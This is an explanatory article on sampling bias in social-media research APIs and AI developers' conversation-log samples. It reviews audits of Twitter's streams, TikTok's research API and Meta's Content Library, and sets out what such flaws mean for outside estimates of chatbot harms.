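# Sampling bias in platform research APIs and what it means for outside audits of AI usage logs

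## Populations, samples and the two kinds of access

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between a sample and the population that researchers use it to describe. It has long been a problem in opinion polling, and it now affects two newer sources of evidence about online behaviour. Social media platforms let approved researchers query part of their data, and AI developers have begun to give outsiders findings from samples of their users' conversations. In both cases, the company decides which records outsiders can learn about, and outsiders then draw conclusions about the full set of records. Some of those conclusions are about safety, including whether a product harms people, how often, and whether the harm is growing.

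Suppose a company holds 100 million chatbot conversations from a period of some weeks and gives a researcher its analysis of 250,000 of them. The analysis classifies 25, or one in 10,000, as harmful. The sample size is realistic. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave three outside groups results from roughly 250,000 conversations each. If the company chose its sample at random and classified every conversation correctly, the researcher could estimate that about 10,000 of the 100 million conversations were harmful. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in sampling, would run from about 6,500 to 15,000. But the researcher has no obvious way to confirm that the sample was random or the classifications correct.

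### From a population to a published figure

The population is all the records, or all the users, that a conclusion is about. The sampling frame is the list of records from which researchers can draw a sample. Survey researchers developed this vocabulary for household and telephone polls, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to the traces people leave on online platforms. The framework separates errors of representation, where researchers get the wrong records, from errors of measurement, where they misread the records they have.

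An invented example shows how the errors arise. A company stores 100,000 conversations in a week, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The prevalence of harm, meaning the share of conversations that are harmful, is therefore 1%. Nobody inside or outside the company knows this figure.

Before any sampling, the company excludes 20,000 conversations from business customers and from users who refused to let it analyse their data. These include 400 of the harmful conversations. The sampling frame now holds 80,000 conversations, 600 of them harmful, and the excluded 20,000 are the coverage gap. A coverage gap exists before anyone draws a sample, as Sen and colleagues point out, so careful sampling cannot close it.

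Next the company picks a quarter of the remaining users at random and takes one conversation from each. Any single conversation from a heavy user is less likely to be selected, even though the procedure looks fair because every user has the same chance. In this example the harmful conversations come mostly from heavy users, so the sample includes one in ten harmless conversations but only one in twenty harmful ones. This is selection bias, which is error that arises because some kinds of record are more likely than others to enter the sample.

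Finally, an AI model classifies the sampled conversations. It misses 10 of the 30 harmful ones and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones. Putting a record in the wrong category like this is called labelling error.

| Stage | Conversations | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| Sampling frame | 80,000 | 600 | 0.75% |
| Sample | 7,970 | 30 | 0.38% |
| Sample as the model labels it | 7,970 | 80 flagged, 20 of them correctly | 1.00% |

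The company publishes a prevalence of 1%, which is correct only because its errors cancel out. Three quarters of the flagged conversations are harmless. With a perfect labelling model, the published figure would have been 0.38%, which is less accurate.

Random error is the part of the error that comes only from chance. If the company repeated its draw by the same rules, 95% of the samples would contain between about 20 and 40 harmful conversations, or 0.25% to 0.5%. If it took one conversation from every user instead of from a quarter of them, the sample would grow fourfold, to about 31,900, and the range would narrow to between 0.31% and 0.44%. The estimate would be more precise but still centred on the wrong number, 0.38%, because a larger sample doesn't change the frame, the selection rule or the labels.

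A real survey failed in this way during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three American surveys with a population benchmark, which is a figure about the whole population from another source. Their benchmark was the vaccination counts of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The biggest survey recruited respondents through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but by May 2021 the survey overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its weekly responses in April were less informative than a simple random sample of 10 people. Another of the surveys, with about 1,000 respondents, recruited by post from address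 lists and supplied internet access to people without it. Its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Part of the explanation was who answered the Facebook survey. Even after statistical adjustment, people without a college degree were nearly 20 points short of their share of the population, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. A company that samples its own logs avoids this weakness because it does not depend on people answering a questionnaire, but its sampling frame can still lack people for reasons connected with harm. OpenAI (2026) excludes users with a declared age under 18 and those who opted out of training from its public usage statistics. An early 2026 version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* also listed as exclusions deleted conversations and the content of users whose accounts the company had deactivated or banned. Such exclusions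 may do little damage to a study of how people use ChatGPT at work. However, a study of misuse would lose many of the people it was about, and a study of harm to minors would include only those who had given no age or a false one.

### Public posts and private conversations

A research API (application programming interface) lets approved researchers query a platform's data by program. The researcher's software sends a request, say for videos from one country in one week, and gets back a structured record for each match. TikTok's *Codebook* lists the fields in a video's record, which include an identifier, the time of creation, the username, the country where the creator registered the account, the description and hashtags, and the numbers of likes, comments, shares and views. The sampling frame covers public videos by creators aged 18 and over and leaves out Canada, so a researcher who retrieved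 every record would still have no data on what 16-year-olds post.

A usage log is a developer's stored record of what users and an AI system said or did. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own portion. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked 300 users to request and donate their ChatGPT records, and obtained about 138,000 conversations. The files held the users' inputs and the system's responses, with identifiers for each conversation and message, the time of creation and the model used. Users could also donate their ratings of responses, a list of the conversations they had shared with others, and uploaded or generated files. Developers may keep more. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, mentions error logs, refusals, violations of usage policy and users' requests to regenerate a response.

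Even a complete log records only what happens on screen. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an unpaid payment. The user may be running a phishing scam or trying to get through an awkward exchange with an associate, and the text is the same in both cases. Some labelling error would therefore remain even if a careful human read every conversation.

The larger difference between the two sources is what an outsider can check. Anyone can open a public video. A researcher can browse the site, list videos, request each one from the research API and see which are missing. They can also watch the videos to check whether the labels are right. Public access can also reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Nicholas recalls that when children ate laundry detergent pods and TikTok seemed to play a part, journalists and researchers could see the videos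 and warn the public.

Only the user and the company have copies of a private conversation, so outsiders have no independent list of conversations to compare with the company's sample. Users can donate their records, as those 300 did, but people with the interest and technical skill to do so may differ from other users. Privacy is a good reason for companies to withhold the text, since people discuss medical, sexual and financial matters with chatbots. The usual compromise is aggregate access, which gives researchers counts and summaries but not the records. In its pilot, Anthropic had its own model answer the researchers' questions about each conversation and shared only the resulting categories and percentages. The company acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that "these errors are hard to catch" when nobody can read the conversations.

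Platforms, like AI developers, hold private data, and European law now gives researchers a way to get some of it. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, sets duties for online intermediaries, with extra obligations for platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million users a month. Its Article 40 gives researchers access to data from these very large services to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that researchers may obtain publicly visible data from the company under certain conditions, but that a national authority must vet them and their project before they can get non-public data.

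### Four kinds of safety claim

How much a flawed sample matters depends on the conclusion drawn from it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude, contains several kinds of conclusion. The study used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

A claim that a harm occurs needs only one genuine case. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". A biased sample may miss cases like these, but any genuine case it contains is enough to support the claim, even with large coverage gaps and heavy selection bias. The danger is labelling error, so the researcher with 25 flagged conversations may say that the harm occurs once somebody has confirmed that at least one of them was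 labelled correctly.

A claim that a harm is rising or falling can be correct even if the sample is biased, as long as the bias stays constant. If a sample always shows half the true share, a doubling in the population still appears as a doubling in the sample. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, particularly after May 2025. They caution that the mix of people who give feedback may have changed over the same period, which could explain part or all of the rise. Bias did change over time in the Facebook vaccination survey. Its error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 by mid-May, so the survey exaggerated the growth in vaccination as well as the level.

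An estimate of how prevalent a harm is depends on every step from population to label, and on what is counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The two figures describe the same problem but differ by a factor of seven. Sen and colleagues warn against treating a number of traces as if it came from an equal number of people, and a few users can account for many messages. Small percentages can also represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. Policymakers want prevalence figures because, as Nicholas argues, they have limited resources and must decide which harms to address first. An error of a factor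 of two or three could change that order.

**A harm is absent or very rare.** Suppose the researcher's sample had contained no harmful conversations. If the true share is p, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit for the rate after zero cases is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such studies, gives the rule but warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless. For 250,000 conversations the limit is 1.2 in 100,000, which still allows for up to 1,200 harmful conversations among 100 million.

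The calculation also assumes that the labelling catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 2,400. The limit also applies only to the sampling frame, so it doesn't bound harm among minors, business customers or banned users whose conversations the company left out. *Missing data as data* makes the related point that having no burglary reports from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence of a safe city than having none from 10% of them.

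Aggregate access also makes it harder to show that a harm is absent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the analysis software drops any cluster of similar conversations with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts, and the company merges some small clusters into larger ones. Both steps protect users' privacy, but they can also keep a rare harm out of the results that researchers receive, even when the harm is present in the sample and the model has described it correctly.

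## Twitter's sampled streams compared with the full record

Unlike chatbot conversations, public posts on Twitter (now X) were once available to outsiders in full. Twitter sold a feed of every public tweet and gave away smaller samples of it. A few research groups obtained both and could measure what the samples left out.

### Four ways to collect tweets

The full feed, or Firehose, delivered every public tweet as users posted it. It was too expensive for most academics, who relied on three free interfaces.

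The filtered stream delivered new tweets that matched a query of keywords, accounts or geographic areas. Twitter capped it at 1% of all tweets being posted at that moment. If a query matched more than that, Twitter sent only some of the matching tweets and did not publish how it chose them.

The 1% stream delivered about one in every hundred public tweets, supposedly at random. Researchers couldn't query it by subject. They could filter the sample afterwards, but they would have only about 1% of the tweets on their subject.

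The search interface looked back over the previous 7 to 10 days. Twitter stated that it returned "top" tweets and never defined the word.

All four drew on the same public tweets, so differences between a free sample and the full feed come mainly from selection bias. The cap alone could distort a trend. *We Don't Know What We Don't Know* (Tromble, Storz and Stockmann, 2017) puts Twitter's traffic at about 6,000 tweets a second, which makes the cap about 60 tweets a second. If the tweets matching a query rose from 60 a second to 120, the researcher would receive 60 both times and see no change.

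### The Syria comparison

Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues made the first detailed comparison in *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013). They ran one query about the conflict in Syria on both the full feed and the filtered stream from 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012. The query covered hashtags such as #syria, #assad and #homs, the account @SyrianRevo, and a rectangular area around the country. The full feed returned 1,280,344 tweets and the filtered stream returned 528,592. On an average day, the filtered stream returned 43.5% of the tweets that the full feed did.

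The sample covered a smaller share of tweets about Syria on days when there were more of them. Morstatter and colleagues suggest that the winter holidays may have reduced Twitter's total traffic and therefore the cap. But the documented cap of 1% of all tweets does not easily explain so large a loss. The query matched about 46,000 tweets a day, while the whole site carried 400 million a day by early 2013. Even if total traffic had been only half that during the study, the cap would have been 2 million tweets a day. Tromble and colleagues note that the 2013 paper doesn't report whether Twitter sent notices that it was limiting the stream.

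To find out whether the sample preserved the ranking of popular hashtags, Morstatter and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Suppose the full feed ranks four hashtags in the order A, B, C, D and the sample ranks them A, C, B, D. Four hashtags make six pairs. Five pairs have the same order in both lists, and one pair, B and C, is reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

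τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Real counts often contain ties, so the researchers used a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂)]

P is the number of agreeing pairs, Q the number of reversed pairs, T₁ the number of pairs tied only in the full feed, and T₂ the number tied only in the sample. If B and C had appeared equally often in the example's sample, tau-b would be 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91.

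Morstatter and colleagues compared hashtag rankings in Twitter's filtered stream with those in the full feed on five days with different levels of coverage. They did this for the top 10 hashtags, the top 20, and so on up to the top 1,000. For long lists, the filtered stream matched the full feed fairly well. For short lists, the results were erratic, and on some days the correlation was negative. They then drew 100 random samples from each day's full feed, each the same size as that day's filtered stream. These samples ranked the top 10 hashtags very accurately, so the filtered stream's errors came from how Twitter selected the tweets, not from how few it sent.

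The sample did better on broad subject matter. The researchers used a program that groups words into topics based on which words tend to appear together. They extracted 100 topics each from the sample and the full record, paired the most similar ones, and measured the difference within each pair on a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies. On the day with the lowest coverage, the average difference was 0.024, compared with 0.017 for random samples of the same size. Random samples were significantly better on four of the five days, but the differences were small in absolute terms, so the sample was adequate for a rough picture of what people were discussing.

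Identifying influential accounts was much harder. In a network of who retweeted (reposted) whom, the sample's top 10 accounts on an average day included only 4.2 of the true top 10, and the sample found 53 of the true top 100. On the worst day, it found none of the top 10. Combining all 28 days identified 73 of the top 100 but still only 4 of the top 10. The researchers did not compare these results with random samples, so sample size alone may explain part of the loss.

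Tweets with a location attached seemed to be an exception, because the filtered stream captured 90% of them. Nearly all the captured ones came from inside the query's rectangle around Syria, where the figures imply coverage of about 99%. Coverage outside the rectangle was 39%. This uneven capture also inflated the share of located tweets from 1.45% in the full feed to 3.17% in the sample, so a researcher with only the sample would have estimated it at more than twice its true value.

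### Which tweets went missing

Tromble and colleagues collected tweets about four American political events in 2017 and matched them one by one against the full feed.

| Event and query | Tweets in full feed | Found in filtered stream | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's inauguration (@realdonaldtrump) | 1,285,922 | 66.7% | no data |
| Trump's address to Congress (#jointsession) | 569,015 | 64.8% | 66.1% |
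| Health-care bill (#ahca) | 122,869 | 100% | 67.0% |
| Interest-rate decision (#fomc) | 1,061 | 99.7% | 84.5% |

The filtered stream was effectively complete for the two smaller events, where the cap did not apply. For the two larger events it lost a third of the tweets, and the losses were not random. Tromble and colleagues calculated 42 rank correlations for these two events, covering hashtags, mentioned accounts and posting accounts, and 40 fell outside the range that random samples would produce. At the inauguration, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.82 for the top ten hashtags but −0.04 for the ten most active accounts, so the sample's ranking of those accounts had essentially no relation to the true one.

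They also estimated which features made a tweet more likely to appear, holding its other recorded features constant. At the inauguration, the odds ratio for retweets was 0.26. If a tweet that wasn't a retweet had a two-in-three chance of capture, or odds of 2 to 1, an otherwise similar retweet would have had odds of 0.52 to 1, a chance of about 34%. During the address to Congress, the ratio was 1.42, which would have raised the retweet's chance to about 74%. The same interface therefore under-represented retweets in January and over-represented them in February, and a researcher without the full feed could not have known which had happened.

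Search results were biased differently from the filtered stream. In the two larger search samples, the odds of capture for tweets from verified accounts (those whose identity Twitter had confirmed) were 1.7 and 2.1 times those for other tweets, while in the filtered stream they were lower. Tweets that quoted another tweet rarely appeared in search results, probably in part because search checked only a tweet's main text for the keyword.

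Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, built a nearly complete record without paying for one. They split a large query into smaller ones that mostly stayed below the cap, which by then was 50 tweets a second, ran them in parallel and merged the results. Over a 30-minute period, their record differed only trivially from the full feed. They also ran the whole query through a single connection, as most researchers did. That connection captured 52.7% of the 114 million tweets matching 25 keywords related to cyberbullying over two weeks in October 2019, and 91.5% of the 54 million tweets linking to YouTube videos.

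The share of tweets lost varied with the time of day, and hourly capture of the cyberbullying tweets ranged from 78% down to 41%. Tweets with YouTube links were less likely to appear if they were in Japanese or Korean, because users posted many of them during the evening in East Asia, when the stream was overloaded. The timing also distorted rankings of users. The 50th most active account appeared as the 15th because it posted mostly when Twitter dropped few tweets.

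Wu and colleagues disagree with Tromble and colleagues about retweets. Wu and colleagues found that retweets made up 64.4% of their complete cyberbullying record and 64.8% of the sample, and concluded that the sampling did not favour any type of tweet. Twitter may have changed its system between 2017 and 2019. Wu and colleagues also compared overall shares, while Tromble and colleagues adjusted for other features of each tweet. A finding about one query in one year was therefore a poor guide to other queries or years.

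When the cap applied, Twitter sent messages with a running count of the tweets it had withheld, and Wu and colleagues found these counts accurate. They could use the counts to work out the capture rate at each moment and weight tweets accordingly, so that a tweet from a period when half the tweets were captured counted as two. This reweighting raised tau for the 100 most active users from 0.73 to 0.85.

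Reweighting could not restore chains of retweets, because it doesn't show who sent the missing ones. The complete record contained about 100,000 tweets with at least 50 retweets each. The sample contained fewer than 30,000 chains of that size, all with gaps. The median time between consecutive retweets was 23 seconds in the complete record and 106 seconds in the sample, so posts appeared to spread much more slowly than they did.

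### Looking for bias without the full feed

Most researchers could not afford the Firehose. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, proposed using the free 1% stream to check the filtered stream. If the 1% stream was random, it would show roughly how a hashtag's use rose and fell, even though it contained few tweets on any one subject.

An initial test compared the 1% stream with the full feed, using tweets containing "syria" from a four-hour period in August 2013. The rank correlation (tau) between the two was 0.99 for the top 10 hashtags. It fell to 0.48 for the top 450, but truly random samples of the same size showed a similar decline. The result was encouraging, but it covered only one keyword on one afternoon.

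The method then works as follows:

1. Count a hashtag's tweets in each hour in both streams, and convert each series to standard scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Draw 100 new samples from the 1% stream with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, to see how much each hour's score varies by chance.
3. Flag any hour in which the filtered stream's score is more than three standard deviations from the bootstrap average.

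For the hashtag #believemovie on 5 August 2013, the method showed that the filtered stream had underrepresented a burst of tweets in the morning and overrepresented several later in the day. The method cannot find every bias, partly because rare hashtags often have hours with no tweets in the 1% stream, which leaves nothing to compare. Standard scores also remove the overall level. If the filtered stream missed half of a hashtag's tweets in every hour, its scores would be unchanged and the method would flag nothing. The method can therefore help check a claim that something is rising or falling, but it cannot confirm an estimate of prevalence.

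The method also depends on the 1% stream being random, and two of the three researchers who developed it later found evidence against that. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that people could deliberately influence what entered the stream, and that technical quirks could skew it by accident. It concluded that researchers should not regard Twitter's samples as random. A mismatch between the two streams could therefore be due to bias in either one.

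### When two samples agree

Two studies seemed more reassuring because they found that samples collected at the same time largely matched. In *Two 1%s Don't Make a Whole*, Joseph, Landwehr and Carley (2014) tracked the same popular keywords through several connections at once. On average, more than 96% of the tweets in one sample appeared in all the others. The remaining tweets did not differ significantly in structure or in the popularity of their authors. In *Do Multiple Listeners to the Public Twitter Sample Stream Receive the Same Tweets?*, Paik and Lin (2015) compared six collections of the 1% stream made in Europe, Asia and the United States over three days. For every pair of collections, at least 99.6% of the tweets found in either were found in both.

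These results matter for replication because two research groups could work on nearly the same data without exchanging it. However, the results do not show that the data represented Twitter. If Twitter had dropped every tweet from verified accounts, two researchers running the same query would still have received identical samples, both missing those accounts. Paik and Lin say their concern is reproducibility, not whether conclusions from the sample hold for Twitter as a whole.

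If two people each drew an independent random sample of 1% of all tweets, only about 1% of the tweets in one sample would appear in the other. An overlap above 99% means that Twitter applied the same fixed rule to every connection. A fixed rule can still produce a good sample if it is unrelated to who posted a tweet or what it contained, but the overlap doesn't show whether it is. Similarly, a company that gave two auditors the same biased sample could expect their reports to match.

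### A nearly complete archive with missing tweets

Twitter later gave academics much better access through its Academic API, which let approved researchers search the public archive back to 2006 and collect up to 10 million tweets a month. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022) tested the API in *This Sample seems to be good enough!* by posting 3,400 tweets that contained a random string of characters. They then searched for the string and found all 3,400 tweets.

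A harder test used 165,267 tweets that researchers had saved from Twitter's 10% stream between 2011 and 2014. When Pfeffer and colleagues repeated the original queries in March 2022, 90,908 of these tweets did not appear. Almost all of the missing tweets no longer existed on the platform or had been made private by users. The search had missed only 421 that were still public. The Academic API found more than 99% of the saved tweets that were still public, but only 45% of all the saved tweets.

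The archive was almost complete for research on tweets still online, but research on everything people had posted would miss the tweets that had become unavailable. About 6% of tweets were unavailable after a day, 11% after ten days and 16% after a month. Harmful tweets were more likely to be missing because Twitter removed abusive tweets and all the tweets of banned accounts. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that someone using the archive to study online abuse might instead measure how well Twitter had removed it.

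### Access today

The Academic API ended in 2023, according to Friday Research (2026), and academics without an institutional agreement now pay the same rates as other customers. In April 2026, X replaced its fixed monthly plans, including the $200 entry-level plan, with pay-per-use charges (Duong, 2026). X limits pay-per-use customers to reading 3 million posts a month. At that rate, it would take more than three years to collect the cyberbullying record that Wu and colleagues collected in two weeks.

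The 1% stream and X's full feed now both require an enterprise account, at a price that X negotiates with each customer. European researchers may regain some access. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers data and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

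## What TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces omit or change

Researchers have no full record of TikTok or Instagram like the one Twitter once sold. To check the research interfaces of TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they have built partial benchmarks from other material, including videos found by guessing web addresses, links donated by users, and the feeds of test accounts. The interfaces omitted some records and returned others with wrong numbers.

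### A random sample of six years of TikTok

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, tried to draw a random sample of the TikTok videos posted between January 2018 and December 2023. On each of 15 days in January 2024, they asked the API for 1,000 random videos from each of the 72 months. They should have received about 1.08 million videos but got 577,517. According to TikTok's documentation, the API counts private and deleted videos towards the number requested but does not return them, which partly explains the shortfall.

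More than 55% of the videos were posted on Saturdays. The first day of the month appeared unusually often, while some dates, such as the 15th, were missing. People post on TikTok every day, so their behaviour cannot explain this pattern, and Corso and colleagues attribute it to a probable API malfunction.

India was the largest source of videos, with more than 12% of the sample. Indonesia and the United States came next, and the United States was the only Western country in the top ten. India's share was over 40% in early 2019 and fell sharply after the Indian government banned TikTok in June 2020.

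The sampling plan affects these percentages because it gave every month the same quota, regardless of how many videos people posted. Suppose users posted 10 million videos in one month of 2019, 40% of them from India, and 100 million in one month of 2023, none from India. India's true share across the two months is 4 million out of 110 million, or 3.6%, but a sample of 1,000 videos from each month would put it at 20%. The real sample therefore probably overstates India's share of everything posted in the six years. Weighting each month by its total would correct this, but *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API does not reveal how many videos a period contains.

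About 15% of the sampled videos used a "viral" hashtag such as #fyp or #foryou. Creators add these hoping to reach the For You feed, the recommended videos TikTok shows each user. Videos with these hashtags had significantly more views and likes than the rest, though the gap narrowed in later years. The hashtags may not have caused the extra views, since creators who use them may also work harder to attract an audience.

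Corso and colleagues also looked for nine hashtags connected with well-known conspiracy theories and found only three, all of them rare. Because TikTok hosts tens of billions of videos, they estimated that conspiracy videos could still number in the hundreds of thousands worldwide. The confidence intervals around the percentages were too narrow to see on a chart, but they don't account for the API drawing most of its videos from Saturdays, or for conspiracy videos that TikTok had already removed.

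### Separating TikTok's patterns from the API's faults

A sample drawn without the API can help to show which of these patterns are real. Every TikTok video has a numerical identifier, and anyone with a valid identifier can open the corresponding public video in a web browser. Written in binary, the identifier has 64 digits, and the first 32 record the second in which the user created the post. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, use this structure to sample TikTok:

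1. Pick a second at random from TikTok's history.
2. Combine it with tens of thousands of candidate values for the other 32 digits, some of which can be held constant.
3. Try each resulting identifier in an automated browser, and save the data whenever a video exists.
4. Repeat with other seconds until the sample is large enough.

If researchers make the same number of guesses for each second, busy seconds produce more videos and every available video has the same chance of selection. This avoids the problem with equal monthly quotas. Most guesses fail, so a sample takes months to build. The method also misses videos that are no longer available when researchers try the address.

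*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) describes a method that uses identifiers to collect more than 99% of the posts from a chosen period. The dataset covers one full hour on TikTok, plus one minute from each hour of a day.

Comment and share counts had much the same distribution in the full hour as in the API sample, with very few on most videos and a great many on a handful. But the most common values in the hour were about 100 views and about 50 likes, and the API sample showed no such peak. The difference may arise because one sample covers an hour and the other covers six years, but a later audit showed that the API was also returning false view counts when Corso and colleagues used it.

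The geographical pattern, by contrast, seems to reflect TikTok itself rather than the API. Zheng and colleagues report that most TikTok videos come from outside the United States, that the app was exceptionally popular in India in the late 2010s, and that it is now most popular in other Asian countries. They think the excess of Saturday videos is a sign that the API's random setting does not work as expected. An outsider with only the API sample would have found surprising results about both countries and days, and would have needed other evidence to know which to believe. There is no comparable check on the 15% figure for viral hashtags.

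Jeon and colleagues tested the random setting again in August 2025, alongside the default one. By default, the API lists matching videos in descending order of identifier, which puts the newest first because identifiers begin with the time of posting. When Jeon and colleagues requested up to 50,000 videos with the keyword "fyp" with the default setting, all the videos they received were posted within a six-minute span, so the sample was not typical of TikTok as a whole.

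The researchers queried each month separately, so the random setting returned videos spread over about 50 months, but it returned only about a tenth of the number they wanted. In a follow-up test, the API's random results lacked the information needed to request a second page, so collection stopped after the first page. TikTok's public documentation does not mention this limit. Jeon and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can verify whether the results are random.

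They also ran the same searches through Apify, a commercial service that copies data from TikTok's public web pages. For #vaccine, the API's default results covered four to five months and Apify's covered more than five years. The two sources shared no videos for any hashtag or keyword, and Apify's videos had far more views, likes, comments and shares. TikTok's web pages may favour popular videos, the API may underrepresent them, or both may be true. The comparison shows that a study's results can depend on the tool, but it can't show which tool is more accurate without a full record of the videos.

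### Wrong counts on the right videos

*Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) compared data from TikTok's research API with TikTok's website. Two teams with separate access accounts did this independently, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data collected before July 2024, the API's view counts were regularly several orders of magnitude lower than the website's. The API also returned wrong counts of likes, comments and shares, omitted some public videos, and made errors when filtering results by username.

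One of the auditors reported in Tech Policy Press' *Why Platform Data Is Essential to Public Health Efforts in Tobacco Control* that the vast majority of the videos were missing more than 90% of their views, and one was missing more than 5 million. Such errors would not change a count of tobacco videos, but they would make a study of how many people had seen them almost worthless.

Corso and colleagues collected their data in January 2024, within the affected period. Their finding that viral hashtags are associated with higher view counts may still hold if the API undercounted views by a similar proportion for all videos. If the undercount was worse for popular videos, the true gap would be larger than the one they found.

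Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, followed seven comedians from the United Kingdom and seven from the United States. They collected the comedians' 2020–2022 videos from a commercial analytics service, from TikTok's website by hand, and from the API. They found 6,373 videos by hand between April and July 2023, and the API returned 7,884 in April 2024.

The API's larger total came entirely from one account, @spencewuah, for which the API returned 2,346 videos and the manual collection found 449. Without that account, the API returned 5,538 videos, about 7% fewer than the 5,924 collected manually. Bai and Gu suggest that the API's count included archived material, such as drafts, that visitors to the site could not see. Extra records for one creator can therefore hide missing records from others in the total and make the API look more complete than the website.

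For ten of the creators, Bai and Gu also compared the engagement counts of videos that appeared in both sources. Their results, adjusted for creator, topic and year, imply that the API's view counts were about 15% lower than the manual ones, its comment counts about 23% higher, and its share counts about two and a half times as high. Like counts did not differ significantly. The API data was collected at least nine months after the manual data, which gave comments and shares time to accumulate, but this delay cannot explain the lower view counts.

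Only about 10% of the videos had speech transcripts. TikTok introduced automatic captions in April 2021 and let creators decide whether to use them. Three of the British creators had no transcripts. Someone searching the transcripts for misinformation from the first year of the pandemic would have found almost none, regardless of what the comedians had said.

### Public videos that the API did not return

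*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling et al., 2025) reports a test of the API by researchers mostly from AI Forensics. They asked it for information on about 260,000 video links from TikTok users who had donated their data. At first, the API returned nothing for 70,239 of the links, or 27%.

The API gave no reasons for the missing videos, so the researchers visited the videos' web pages to see which still existed. The API accepts up to 100 identifiers per request, and they found that if some belonged to videos that were no longer public, it sometimes failed to return public videos from the same batch. They recovered some of these by regrouping the identifiers and then requesting them one at a time. At the permitted 1,000 requests a day, checking the remaining videos individually would have taken about two months.

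| Outcome for the 70,239 videos | Share of these videos | Share of all donated links |
|---|---|---|
| Returned after further attempts | 18% | 5% |
| Deleted, private or visible only to friends | 36% | 10% |
| Public, but from Canada or marked as an advertisement | about 25% | 7% |
| Public, with no known reason for omission | 21% | 6% |

About one in eight of the donated links therefore led to a video that anyone could watch but the API did not return. TikTok discloses that it excludes Canadian creators. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found no stated reason for the almost 10,000 missing advertisements. Some of the 21% may have come from people under 18, whom TikTok also excludes, but a random check did not support this as the only explanation.

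Videos from TikTok itself were also missing, including one with more than 30 million views in which the chief executive responded to the bill to ban the app in the United States. The list had only 32 company videos, too few to affect any overall percentage. But a researcher studying TikTok's campaign against the ban would have missed the most important piece of evidence.

In a second test, which did not depend on donors, the researchers recorded the first 100 videos on the German For You feed each day for a week in May 2025, without logging in. They then chose ten random videos from each creator who had posted enough of them, leaving out Canadian accounts and videos less than three days old. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the 339 creators and none for 1.5%. The creators with no available videos included the British newspaper The Sun, which had 30 million followers. Losses concentrated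 in particular accounts are harder to deal with than random losses, because a study of news on TikTok could miss a major outlet entirely while most other accounts looked complete.

### What two test accounts saw

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from what appears on a user's screen. They created two test accounts, both presented as adult men in Switzerland. They used one to scroll through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and the other to scroll through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both feeds recommend public posts from accounts the user may not follow.

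The test accounts followed politicians, parties and political media. An AI model rated each post for its relevance to the election, and the accounts liked the posts that scored highly, which encouraged the platforms to recommend similar posts. In more than 200 hours of scrolling, the accounts recorded over 4,000 posts. Bekavac and Mayer included all of these posts, political or not, in the comparison.

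Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in TikTok's research API and in the Meta Content Library, Meta's equivalent for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They could easily match TikTok posts by identifier. Meta's library assigns its own identifiers and can't look up a post by its web address, so they first found the account and then searched for the post's caption. They checked 79 posts without captions and 35 with duplicate captions by hand.

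Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts. Meta's library had long left out accounts with few followers, and the researchers calculated how much of the Instagram feed would meet each follower minimum Meta had used.

| Minimum number of followers | When Meta introduced it | Posts in the feed from accounts above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | before November 2024 | 50.65% |
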